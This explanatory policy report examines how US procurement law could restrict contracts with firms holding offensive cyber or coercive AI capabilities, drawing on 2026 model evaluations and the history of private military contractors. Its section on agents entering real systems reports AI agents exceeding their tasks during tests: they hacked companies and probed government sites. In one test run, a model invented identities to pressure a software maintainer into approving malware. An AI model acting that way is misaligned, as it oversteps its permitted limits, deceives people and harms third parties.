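# Restricting government contracts with private firms that hold coercive or offensive AI capabilities

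## How governments choose, limit and exclude contractors

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. In the United States, these purchases now include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and software and services for breaking into computer systems. A firm that sells either may itself be able to attack or coerce others, whether or not it intends to. Through procurement law, governments could refuse to deal with such firms, keep certain work from them, or attach terms to their contracts. Choosing among these options requires some knowledge of how an ordinary purchase works.

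The Pentagon's contracts with AI firms are small by the standards of defence spending. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million to develop military uses of their general-purpose models, according to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, put the defence money earmarked for nine AI firms at more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year, out of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

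### A rulebook halfway through a rewrite

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how US federal agencies buy things, is going through its first comprehensive revision since 1984, begun in 2025 under Executive Order 14275. In the first of two phases, the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, issued model replacement text for each part of the FAR. Agencies adopted that text through "class deviations", standing instructions to contracting officers to follow the new wording in place of the codified one. The Department of Defense (DoD) did this for service contracts from February 1, 2026. The second phase is formal rulemaking with public comment, so the model text that most contracting officers now follow is not final. The Council had released eight of its twelve planned proposals by late September, according to National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026).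 MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reports that a senior budget official described the rewrite on November 9 as still unfinished.

The 2025 rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) left most of the rules and procedures described below intact. Congress requires much of this by statute, so the changes to the part on contractor qualifications mainly shortened the text and put it in plainer language, according to Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations* (2025).

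The difference between statute and regulation is about to matter more, though. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, describes a new process for reviewing the rules, with public input, at least every four years. Lawyers disagree about whether sections will expire automatically. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, every section that no statute requires will expire after four years unless the FAR Council renews it. Mondaq's *Unpacking FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) reports that automatic expiry appeared in the 2025 model text but that the Council has since dropped it. The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because Schwabe's lawyers also accept that a section stays in the code until a rulemaking removes it. On either reading, a restriction on AI suppliers would have to be defended again every few years if it rested on regulation alone, but not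 if Congress had enacted it.

### One purchase, from solicitation to termination

Ledgate, an invented firm, sells a federal health agency access to a frontier model it has trained, and agency staff use the model to summarise medical claims. A second team at Ledgate builds tools that find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and sells them to a military command.

The health agency first works out what it needs and who sells it. Under the proposed rules, its staff would look first for commercial products on existing government-wide contracts, then for other commercial products, and only then for something custom-made. The agency then issues a solicitation, the document that invites offers and sets the terms for accepting one. A restriction can enter at this stage at the earliest, because a bidder who will not accept a mandatory term cannot win.

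The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government-wide contracts, issued a clause for language models in September 2026, effective October 19. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause sets rules for safeguarding government data. It applies only where the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Ledgate's claims summariser would meet both conditions if the health agency bought it through GSA. The first draft, in March, went much further and prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. GSA removed that ban in June after industry objected to the draft's breadth. GSA issued the clause as a deviation, which is an exception to the standard rules. Under the September proposals,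 an agency would generally need a deviation to add any clause that the FAR does not itself prescribe for commercial purchases, including its own special terms for commercial AI.

Offers come in, and the agency compares and negotiates them. Before signing, the contracting officer, who is the official with power to bind the government, must make a responsibility determination: an affirmative finding that this bidder is fit to perform this contract. The rewritten Part 9, in *FAR Overhaul*, lists the standards. The bidder needs

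- adequate money, or the ability to get it
- the ability to meet the delivery schedule
- a satisfactory record of performance
- a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics
- the necessary organisation, skills and controls, including safety programmes where they are relevant
- the necessary equipment and facilities
- eligibility under any other law that applies.

All but the last of these standards exclude bidders who fall short in some way. They give a contracting officer no grounds to reject a firm for being too capable, and Ledgate's offensive tools would, if anything, count as evidence of technical skill. If Congress barred holders of some capability from federal contracts, a contracting officer would apply the bar through the last standard, and the others would not need to change. The September proposals keep this structure. They mostly restore older guidance on how to weigh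 a poor performance record, according to the law firm Wiley's analysis, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

A contracting officer also checks for an organizational conflict of interest, which arises when a firm's other work could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. If the command paid Ledgate to evaluate rival firms' cyber tools, or the health agency had Ledgate draft the specifications for the next model the agency meant to buy, Ledgate might have to stay out of the later competition. These rules address divided loyalty, which a very dangerous firm may not have. They also remain in place for now. The Council had planned to move them to another part of the FAR, but Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the Council postponed the move and promised a policy later.

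#### Suspension and debarment

A responsibility determination applies to one bidder for one contract, whereas suspension and debarment apply across the whole executive branch. Suspension is a temporary exclusion while an investigation or legal proceeding is pending, and debarment is an exclusion for a stated period. A firm becomes ineligible as soon as an agency proposes to debar it, and then has 30 days to respond before the agency decides. An agency head can still do business with an excluded firm by stating a compelling reason in writing.

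Most causes for debarment are things a firm has done, such as fraud, bribery, tax evasion or serious breach of a contract. A catch-all also covers "any other cause of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects the firm's present responsibility. That wording might let an agency debar Ledgate merely for what it is able to do, but the rest of the text fits such a use badly. Agencies may debar only to protect the government, never to punish. Nearly all the factors an official should weigh also presuppose misconduct, such as whether the firm reported it, investigated it and disciplined those responsible. A firm that has simply trained a very capable model has no misconduct to report. An agency would more likely act through contract terms. The rewrite makes failure to comply with a clause on diversity programmes a new cause for debarment, and the same drafting would work for a clause about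 AI.

#### Performance and termination

Once work starts, restrictions also apply to subcontractors. The prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, must check that its subcontractors are responsible and copy certain clauses of its own contract into theirs. Lawyers call these "flow-down" clauses. The set required for commercial subcontracts is deliberately limited, and each of the June proposals has a table listing them, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*.

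Exclusion extends less reliably to subcontracts. If an agency debarred Ledgate, no prime contractor could give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason, unless the subcontract was for a commercially available off-the-shelf item. A frontier model that Ledgate sells in the same form to everybody could well count as one. The health agency might then still get Ledgate's model inside another company's product, at least where the subcontract did not need the government's consent.

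Debarment also does not cancel the contracts a firm already has. Agencies may let them run, but need a compelling reason to add new work, exercise options or extend the term. To get out sooner, an agency can terminate for default, if the contractor has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault but leaves the government to settle the contractor's costs. The June proposals would give the contractor 90 days to submit its settlement claim, down from a year. Termination for convenience is the easiest exit for an agency that has changed its mind about Ledgate, but it works one contract at a time and does not stop other agencies from buying.

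### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The military command may never go through these steps. Congress has authorised some agencies to use "other transaction" agreements, flexible deals meant mainly for research and prototypes, and the FAR does not govern them. When a commenter on its debarment rules raised these agreements, the FAR Council replied in a Federal Register notice (Justia, 2025) that neither they nor grants "are covered in the FAR". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the Pentagon has made such agreements a priority. They reduce bureaucracy, but one expert told the magazine that they are also a perfect vehicle for sweetheart deals. The FAR rewrite assumes that agencies will use them. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) describes proposed language on when agencies may use them alongside ordinary research solicitations.

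Restricting AI suppliers by amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) would leave a serious gap, because the FAR generally does not govern agreements known as "other transactions". The amended rule would bind a health agency buying a summariser under an ordinary contract, but could miss a military command buying offensive tools through an other transaction. Debarment may carry over in part, because agencies must also apply a FAR exclusion to grants, loans and other "nonprocurement" dealings, but the examples in the FAR's definition of that term do not include other transactions. Congress could write a statute that covers both kinds of agreement.

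### The firm, the product, the work and the customer's use

People who argue about "banning" an AI company from government work often have different bans in mind. A restriction can apply to any of four things, with quite different consequences for Ledgate.

US law already excludes some firms from government contracts because of what they are or offer, with no need to prove misconduct. The closest precedent is the bar on quasi-military armed forces for hire, which dates from the era of the Pinkerton detectives. Under *37.109 Services of quasi-military armed forces*, agencies may not contract with an organisation that offers such forces, "regardless of the contract's character", so it could not sell the government accounting services either. A firm is not barred merely for providing armed guards. The rewritten Part 37 keeps a section of the same name, now numbered 37.802-2, and the prohibition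 rests on a statute that the Council cannot repeal. Another rule excludes certain companies that have reincorporated abroad. A ban on firms that hold dangerous capabilities would work in the same way.

Other rules apply to the product. From December 23, 2027, a statute will bar agencies from buying products or services that include certain semiconductors, and the FAR Council is now writing that ban into the regulation. The government can also designate a product, as well as a supplier, as a supply chain risk if it finds that it endangers government systems.

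Some restrictions apply to a task rather than a firm or product, and bar the government from contracting it out. The defence department's supplement to the FAR prohibits contracting for firefighting or security-guard functions (copy at Lexaris, *48 CFR Part 237*). The broadest rule of this type reserves "inherently governmental functions" for public employees.

Legislators can forbid an agency to use a tool in some way, whoever supplied it. A supplier can also write limits on use into its licence, and the government often accepts them. The September proposals reaffirm that agencies take commercial software on its standard commercial licence, unless the licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs. The second exception gives agencies plenty of room to refuse a supplier's limits.

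| Restriction attaches to | Health agency's contract for the model | Military command's contract for cyber tools |
|---|---|---|
| The firm (no contracts with sellers of offensive cyber tools) | Barred, although the agency buys no such tools | Barred |
| The product (no purchases of Ledgate's cyber tools) | Unaffected | Barred, but Ledgate may offer something else |
| The work (no contractor may carry out an attack) | Unaffected | Ledgate may deliver the tools but may not operate them against a target |
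| The customer's use (no automated denial of claims; no use on domestic networks) | The agency keeps the model and gives up one use of it | The command keeps the tools and gives up one class of target |

The categories can overlap in practice. If Ledgate built its cyber tools on top of the same frontier model, a product ban on the model would cover both contracts and closely resemble a ban on the firm. Debarment, a firm-level rule, normally covers every division of a company, but the official who imposes it may limit it to particular divisions or commodities, which for Ledgate could mean the cyber team alone. Ledgate might also move that team into a separate company before anyone acted. Contracting officers generally treat affiliates as separate entities when they judge responsibility, and debarment extends to an affiliate only if the official names it and gives it a chance to respond.

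The firm-level rule is the only one under which the health agency loses the summariser because of something Ledgate sells to another customer. Whether that is a defect or the rule's purpose depends on whether holding a dangerous capability should count against a bidder at all and, if so, for which contracts.

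## What it means for a firm to hold a coercive or offensive AI capability

A contracting officer must be able to recognise firms that hold dangerous capabilities in order to turn them away. An *offensive cyber capability* is the means to enter, disrupt or damage other people's computer systems without their consent. A *coercive capability* is the means to compel people or institutions by force, surveillance, disruption or the threat of them. The two overlap. A firm that can shut down a hospital's network has both, because it can use the threat of a shutdown to make demands. A firm whose software tracks protesters across street cameras has a coercive capability, even if it has never broken into a computer. A *holder* is a private firm that possesses either capability, whether or not it sells or uses it.

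### Offensive or merely dual-use

"Dual-use" describes things with both peaceful and harmful applications. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the term to AI cyber skills in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The label is accurate but doesn't help sort bidders, because it covers both a laptop and a model that can take over a company's network unaided.

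A legitimate purpose does not distinguish harmless capabilities from offensive ones either, because offensive capabilities can have legitimate uses too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos to look for flaws in software. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), and across all the partners the model flagged more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. An attacker with the same list could exploit any flaws that had not yet been fixed.

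A better test is how much an attacker would still have to add. A capability is offensive if the firm's system can do the harmful act itself, or most of the skilled work in it, and merely dual-use if it supplies only an ingredient. A model that can complete an intrusion once it has a target and network access is offensive, because the attacker has to add little beyond the intention. A laptop is dual-use, because the attacker has to add all the skill. The same test works for coercion. Software that picks one person out of a city's camera footage and reports where they sleep does the skilled work, whereas a database of addresses is only an ingredient. The difference is one of degree, so there will be disputes over borderline cases.

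The "system" here includes more than the model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the large US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, locates the risk in the model together with its tools, its autonomy and its "harness", the software that lets a model run commands and keep working towards a goal. Booz Allen urges the government to speed up its work on AI offence and stands to gain if it does. But AISI's tests support the claim that the risk depends on more than the model, because the same models got further when AISI let them work for longer.

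Ordinary customers get less capability from a model than its developer has, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested whether people could trick its GPT-6 Astra model into giving forbidden cyber help, and the model refused 91.5% of the requests (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A firm that can switch these safeguards off holds whatever its model can do without them.

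### Possessing, offering, operating and using

Suppose Ledgate, the invented firm that sells a claims summariser and a line of cyber tools, had no cyber business until it trained a model that could break into networks. At first only its researchers can reach the model, so Ledgate only possesses the capability. In spring it sells access to the military command, and so offers the capability. In summer the command has Ledgate's engineers run the model against a foreign server, which makes Ledgate an operator. In autumn Ledgate's managers use the model to read a competitor's email, so the firm has now used the capability for its own purposes. A ban on firms that hold the capability would exclude Ledgate as soon as it trained the model, while a ban on firms that attack others for their own purposes would not exclude it until autumn.

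A general-purpose AI laboratory can go from possessing an offensive capability to offering it without changing its model. ECO's *Pentágono quer reforçar operações de ciberespionagem com empresas privadas*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic has publicly signalled it would let the Pentagon use its strongest models in offensive cyber operations. Start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the promise of selling hacking tools to the government. ECO also describes drafts of a Pentagon strategy that would encourage contractors to support offensive operations, so some of these suppliers may also come to conduct operations themselves.

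Criminal law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, and in June 2026 President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise such cases when they involve AI (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026). But the main US statute applies to "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that prosecutors may struggle to show that a person did so when an autonomous system acted. A procurement rule would also need to settle who is responsible, and the simplest approach is to treat what an AI agent does as the act of the firm that ran it.

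The table applies the definitions to eight kinds of firm, and assumes that each sticks to its normal business.

| Firm | Possesses the capability | Offers it for sale | Operates it for a client | Uses it on its own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory whose general model finds and exploits software flaws | Yes | Only if some customers get the model's full cyber skills | Not usually | Not on purpose, but its agents may do so during tests |
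| Start-up that sells hacking tools only to the military | Yes | Yes, to one customer | Only if its staff run the tools | No |
| Spyware vendor | Yes, both offensive and coercive | Yes | Only if it runs the surveillance for the customer | No |
| Surveillance analytics firm | Coercive, if the software identifies or tracks individuals | Yes | Only if its analysts do the tracking | No |
| Maker of autonomous drones | Coercive, if the drones carry weapons or follow people | Yes | Only if its crews run the missions | No |
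| Cloud host of another firm's model | Only if it can run the model without the developer's safeguards | Resells access on the developer's terms | No | No |
| Consultancy with ordinary model access | No | No | No | No |
| Defensive security firm with the same skills | Yes | Sells the skill for use on clients who consent | No, because the client consents | No |

Defensive security firms are the most awkward case for a ban on contracts with firms that hold these capabilities. Their staff break into clients' networks, at the clients' request, to find weak points before attackers do. The clients' consent makes the work lawful, but the staff use the same methods as attackers. Unless legislators wrote an exception, the ban would stop the government from hiring firms that protect its systems. The exception would have to depend on what a firm does with its skills, so the rule would no longer really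 be about possession.

The military start-up raises the opposite difficulty. It sells only to the government, so a ban on sellers would exclude it for doing what the government asked. Legislators could count only sales to other buyers, as some rules on commercial spyware do. That would exclude most spyware vendors but not the start-up.

Whether the cloud host holds the capability depends on details that a contracting officer would not normally see. The host stores the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If technical locks and the developer's contract keep the host from running them freely, it is closer to a storage provider than a holder. Otherwise it holds the same capability as the developer. The consultancy could also become a holder without training a model. In Booz Allen's tests, a leading frontier model carried out an attack on a real network from beginning to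 end, and a consultancy that built a similar system around a model with loosened safeguards would hold that capability.

A rule limited to offensive cyber capabilities would not cover surveillance analytics firms or drone makers, because neither needs to enter anyone's computer. Adding the word "coercive" would cover both. But most of the public testing in 2026 concerned cyber skills, so an agency would have much less evidence for deciding whether a tracking product was coercive. It would have to look at what the product does and to whom.

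### What general models could do in 2026

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first general-purpose model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The attack covers about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

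AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves systems that run industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. So within weeks, two firms instead of one had a model that could complete The Last Ones, and Claude Mythos Preview had gained a capability without changing its name. An agency that had cleared it in April would have been wrong about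 its capabilities in May.

OpenAI's announcements about Astra came next. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stated that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its own framework for dangerous capabilities. On September 1 it declared that Astra had. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

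- it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, Astra compromised a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Two days after the designation, OpenAI released Astra with extra protections and at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

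Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, and the examples it describes in detail do not show success against "many" critical systems. Some outside evidence offers limited support for the same conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security start-up that tests frontier models, gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top tier.

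AISI then built a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way to compromise it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the target in every run that finished, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

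AISI ran these tests without the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat them. The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff. It was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real company networks. A setup error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

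Even with those limits, the results meet the test for an offensive capability. The models did the skilled work, and a person would have had to supply a target, access and about as much money as a hotel room costs. The results also show that OpenAI, which can run the model without safeguards, holds the capability more clearly than do the customers who cannot.

### When agents entered real systems

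In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories also got into other people's systems. An agent is a model that acts through software tools with little supervision. In most of these cases, the agent was being tested on its hacking skills. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the main disclosures.

OpenAI announced in July that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while it was supposed to be in an isolated test environment with reduced safeguards. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed in September, only after the Wall Street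 Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

Governments were affected too. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics in June. The portal held aggregate data, and the Australian government found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to break into websites of the US Education Department and Canada's national archives. It traced the Education Department attempts to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, but could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to the company. OpenAI's agents also read public information on the sites of two other US agencies, which is not an intrusion.

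In one of AISI's own cyber tests, agents took sustained action against real people beyond the limits of their task, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by October. Anthropic later described a test run by AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware, which is closer to coercion than anything in the simulations.

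Unlike the simulations, the incidents involved real targets, but they are weaker evidence of high skill. In the Google cases, the model got in with passwords it guessed or found publicly available. The companies also chose what to look for and when to publish, so the list is probably incomplete.

The effect of a rule against firms using offensive capabilities on their own account would depend almost entirely on how it treats intent. If an AI agent's act counts as its firm's act, the rule would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and with them many of the models a government agency might want to buy. If the rule requires that someone at the firm meant to attack, it would cover none of the disclosed cases. A sensible middle position is to judge the firm by whether it took adequate care to contain its agents and how quickly it told the victims. US contracting officers must already find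 that a bidder has the necessary controls and a satisfactory record, so they could consider such failures without a new ban.

### Where to set the threshold

A ban on possession has to define which AI systems are too capable. Legislators could base the definition on a test score, the computing power used in training, the developer's own declaration, or a government list.

A test score comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend. They succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that the tests could barely measure them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months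 building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

A statute that named a particular test and pass mark might cover one firm when enacted and most serious developers a year or two later. That wider coverage could be right if the danger at that score stayed the same, but defences also improve, partly with the help of the same models, and a score that is alarming one year may be ordinary the next. A statute would do better to name a body that sets the test and to require a new test every year.

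Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to apply. The developer knows the figure before the model is finished, and an auditor can check it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, recommends a public screen based on compute or capability, backed by classified tests. She compares it with export controls, which set public cut-offs for encryption and computer hardware so that companies know their obligations.

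A training compute threshold makes sense as a screen but not as the final test, because it would cover a very large model with little cyber skill and could miss a small one built for hacking. It also leaves out the computing power a customer spends when using the model, although AISI's results kept improving with more of it. As training methods become more efficient, the same skill will need less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more firms each year.

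Developers' declarations can be the fastest method, because developers see their models first. OpenAI changed its assessment from "cannot rule out" to Critical in less than four weeks, before anyone outside the company could buy the model. But the declaration carried no procurement penalty at the time. If it had meant losing federal contracts, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to keep testing until it got a different result. Developers also write their own definitions, and a company with no framework has nothing to declare.

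The Pentagon already relies on AI companies to some extent, and its contracts schedule them to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the companies will choose and pay those auditors, the audits will remove only part of the conflict.

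A government list would be easiest for contracting officers to use, because they could simply look up a bidder. The United States has something similar under Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

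That list would be a poor basis for exclusion. Testing is voluntary, so a ban on the makers of covered models would mainly affect firms that had volunteered. The criteria are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. A bidder could hardly contest a finding without knowing the standard. The NSA also sets the standard and applies it itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since they take no money from the developers. That would improve the list, but the government would still have to publish its criteria before it could fairly use them against a bidder.

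Open-weight models are a problem for all four methods because anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of the published weights and remove the safeguards. In June, R&D World judged that these models were below the government's line for now. Booz Allen finds that both Chinese and American models already have meaningful offensive capabilities and that the wider field is catching up quickly. Cost is unlikely to slow that progress. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its open-weight V4-Pro model, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

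Once an open-weight model passes the threshold, every firm that downloads it becomes a holder, including the consultancy in the table. A list can include the model but not everyone with a copy, and the original developer may never bid for a US contract. A contracting officer would then learn almost nothing about a bidder from the fact that it holds the capability. Bidders would still differ in what they sell, whom they attack for clients and how well they control their own agents. If legislators adopt a ban on possession, they should give it an expiry date and have the assessors check at each renewal whether anyone can already download the same capability.

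## How these firms differ from traditional armed contractors

When many bidders have the same capability, a government needs to know how each is likely to behave and what leverage the government has over them. Governments have faced this problem with armed contractors, the private firms that supply people who carry or use weapons. Scholars and diplomats developed much of the thinking about these contractors between the late 1990s and 2010. How far that thinking applies to AI firms depends on how similar the two kinds of firm are.

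### What hiring force does to the state

In the best-known description of the modern industry, the political scientist Peter Singer defined a "privatized military firm" as a profit-driven company that sells professional services closely tied to warfare (*Corporate Warriors*, 2002). Its client could be a failing government, a mining company or a drug cartel. *The Privatized Military Industry Classified*, a chapter in the book that followed, divides the industry into three kinds of firm. Provider firms fight, as the South African company Executive Outcomes did for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. Consultant firms such as MPRI, which retired American officers founded, train and advise. Support firms such as Brown & Root run the camps, kitchens and supply lines.

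Providers are a small part of the industry, although they attract most of the fear. Deborah Avant, another political scientist, sorts contracts rather than firms, because one company may guard a site in one country and train an army in another. Her method suits AI firms better. Ledgate does support work when it supplies the health agency's claims summariser, but if its engineers run cyber tools against a target for the military command, it is a provider under that contract. It might use the same model for both, whereas Brown & Root would have had to recruit soldiers to become a provider.

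*The Market for Force* (Avant, 2005) is mainly about what happens to control over force when a state buys it. It reports that one in ten of the people the United States deployed in the 2003 Iraq war worked for private security companies, doing work that soldiers used to do. The chapter *Private security and the control of force* distinguishes three meanings of control. Functional control is about whether force serves the state's goals, and political control is about who within the state decides. Social control is about whether force reflects society's values, including the idea that only states should wield it.

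A government that hires a firm tends to gain functional control but lose some other kinds of control. Avant's *Selling Security* illustrates this with MPRI's work in Croatia, which the State Department licensed in 1994. Retired American generals advised the Croatian army, whose victories helped bring about the Dayton peace accords, while the United States stayed officially neutral. Officials were pleased, but Congress received advance notice only of licences for services worth more than $50 million, and voters learned less than they would have about a military deployment. South Africa restricted its own firms more tightly. It preserved its political processes and the principle that states monopolise force, but lost influence over what those firms did abroad. A government that excluded AI firms would risk a similar loss of influence.

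The economist Bruce Benson disputes part of this picture. In a review also titled *The Market for Force*, he argues that contracting out does not hand control to the market, because officials and interest groups still determine what the government buys. That is true of the decision to buy, but it does not address Avant's concern that buying strengthens the executive against the legislature. Her evidence on the wider effects is thinner. *The Implications of Marketized Security for IR Theory* (Avant 2006) presents her claims about how democracies will behave as propositions for others to test.

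### The rules that followed

In September 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which came out of an initiative by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It restates existing law on private military and security companies in armed conflict and lists good practices, but ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) states that the document is not binding. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations support it.

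Under the Montreux Document, a state keeps its own legal obligations when it hires a firm. The contract alone does not make the state responsible for the firm's violations, but the state is responsible in certain circumstances, such as when the firm's personnel act on the state's instructions or under its effective control. The document's good practices include deciding which services the state will not outsource, checking a bidder's past conduct, considering a performance bond, and keeping the power to remove individuals from the job. Under these practices, as under the US rules on contractor responsibility, a firm's capability does not count against it.

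The Montreux Document covers any business that provides military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves", and those services include maintaining and operating weapons systems. This probably includes a company that runs a cyber weapon for a state during a war, but probably not a laboratory that sells the same state a general-purpose model, unless the laboratory's updates amount to maintaining a weapon.

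In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in Geneva, promising to limit their use of force, vet their staff and report incidents. Since 2013 an association of companies, governments and civil society groups has overseen compliance. The State Department then required firms bidding to guard its diplomats abroad to join the association, so a firm that ignored the voluntary code could lose business.

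Criminal law was slow to cover armed contractors working abroad. On September 16, 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater, working for the State Department, killed 17 Iraqis in Nisour Square in Baghdad. An order from the occupation period shielded them from Iraqi courts. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 allows US courts to try serious crimes by people who work for the armed forces abroad, and since 2004 it has also covered other agencies' contractors if their work supports a Defense Department mission. The guards argued that protecting diplomats did not qualify, but an appeals court rejected the argument in 2017. Prosecutors eventually won convictions against four of the guards, all of whom President Trump pardoned in December 2020.

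### The United Nations and "cyber mercenaries"

The UN working group on mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, was the first UN body to apply ideas about mercenaries to hacking at any length. It identified "cybermercenaries" as a category in 2020 and devoted its 2021 report to them, according to the CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks. The group's chair, Jelena Aparac, told the General Assembly's human rights committee that private actors were profiting from cyber capabilities that could violate human rights in war or peace (United Nations, *Cybersecurity Actors Becoming Extensions of State Power, Independent Expert Warns Third Committee*). She wanted states to stop recruiting, using, financing and training such actors (Scoop, 2021).

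Few of these firms meet the legal definition of a mercenary. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a mercenary must meet six conditions, including taking a direct part in hostilities and not being a national of a country in the conflict. An American company that hacks for the American government fails the nationality condition. The working group therefore also uses the broader term "mercenary-related" actors, which has much less basis in law. That term covers both firms that sell surveillance software and firms that carry out attacks, although a procurement rule would need to treat suppliers and operators differently.

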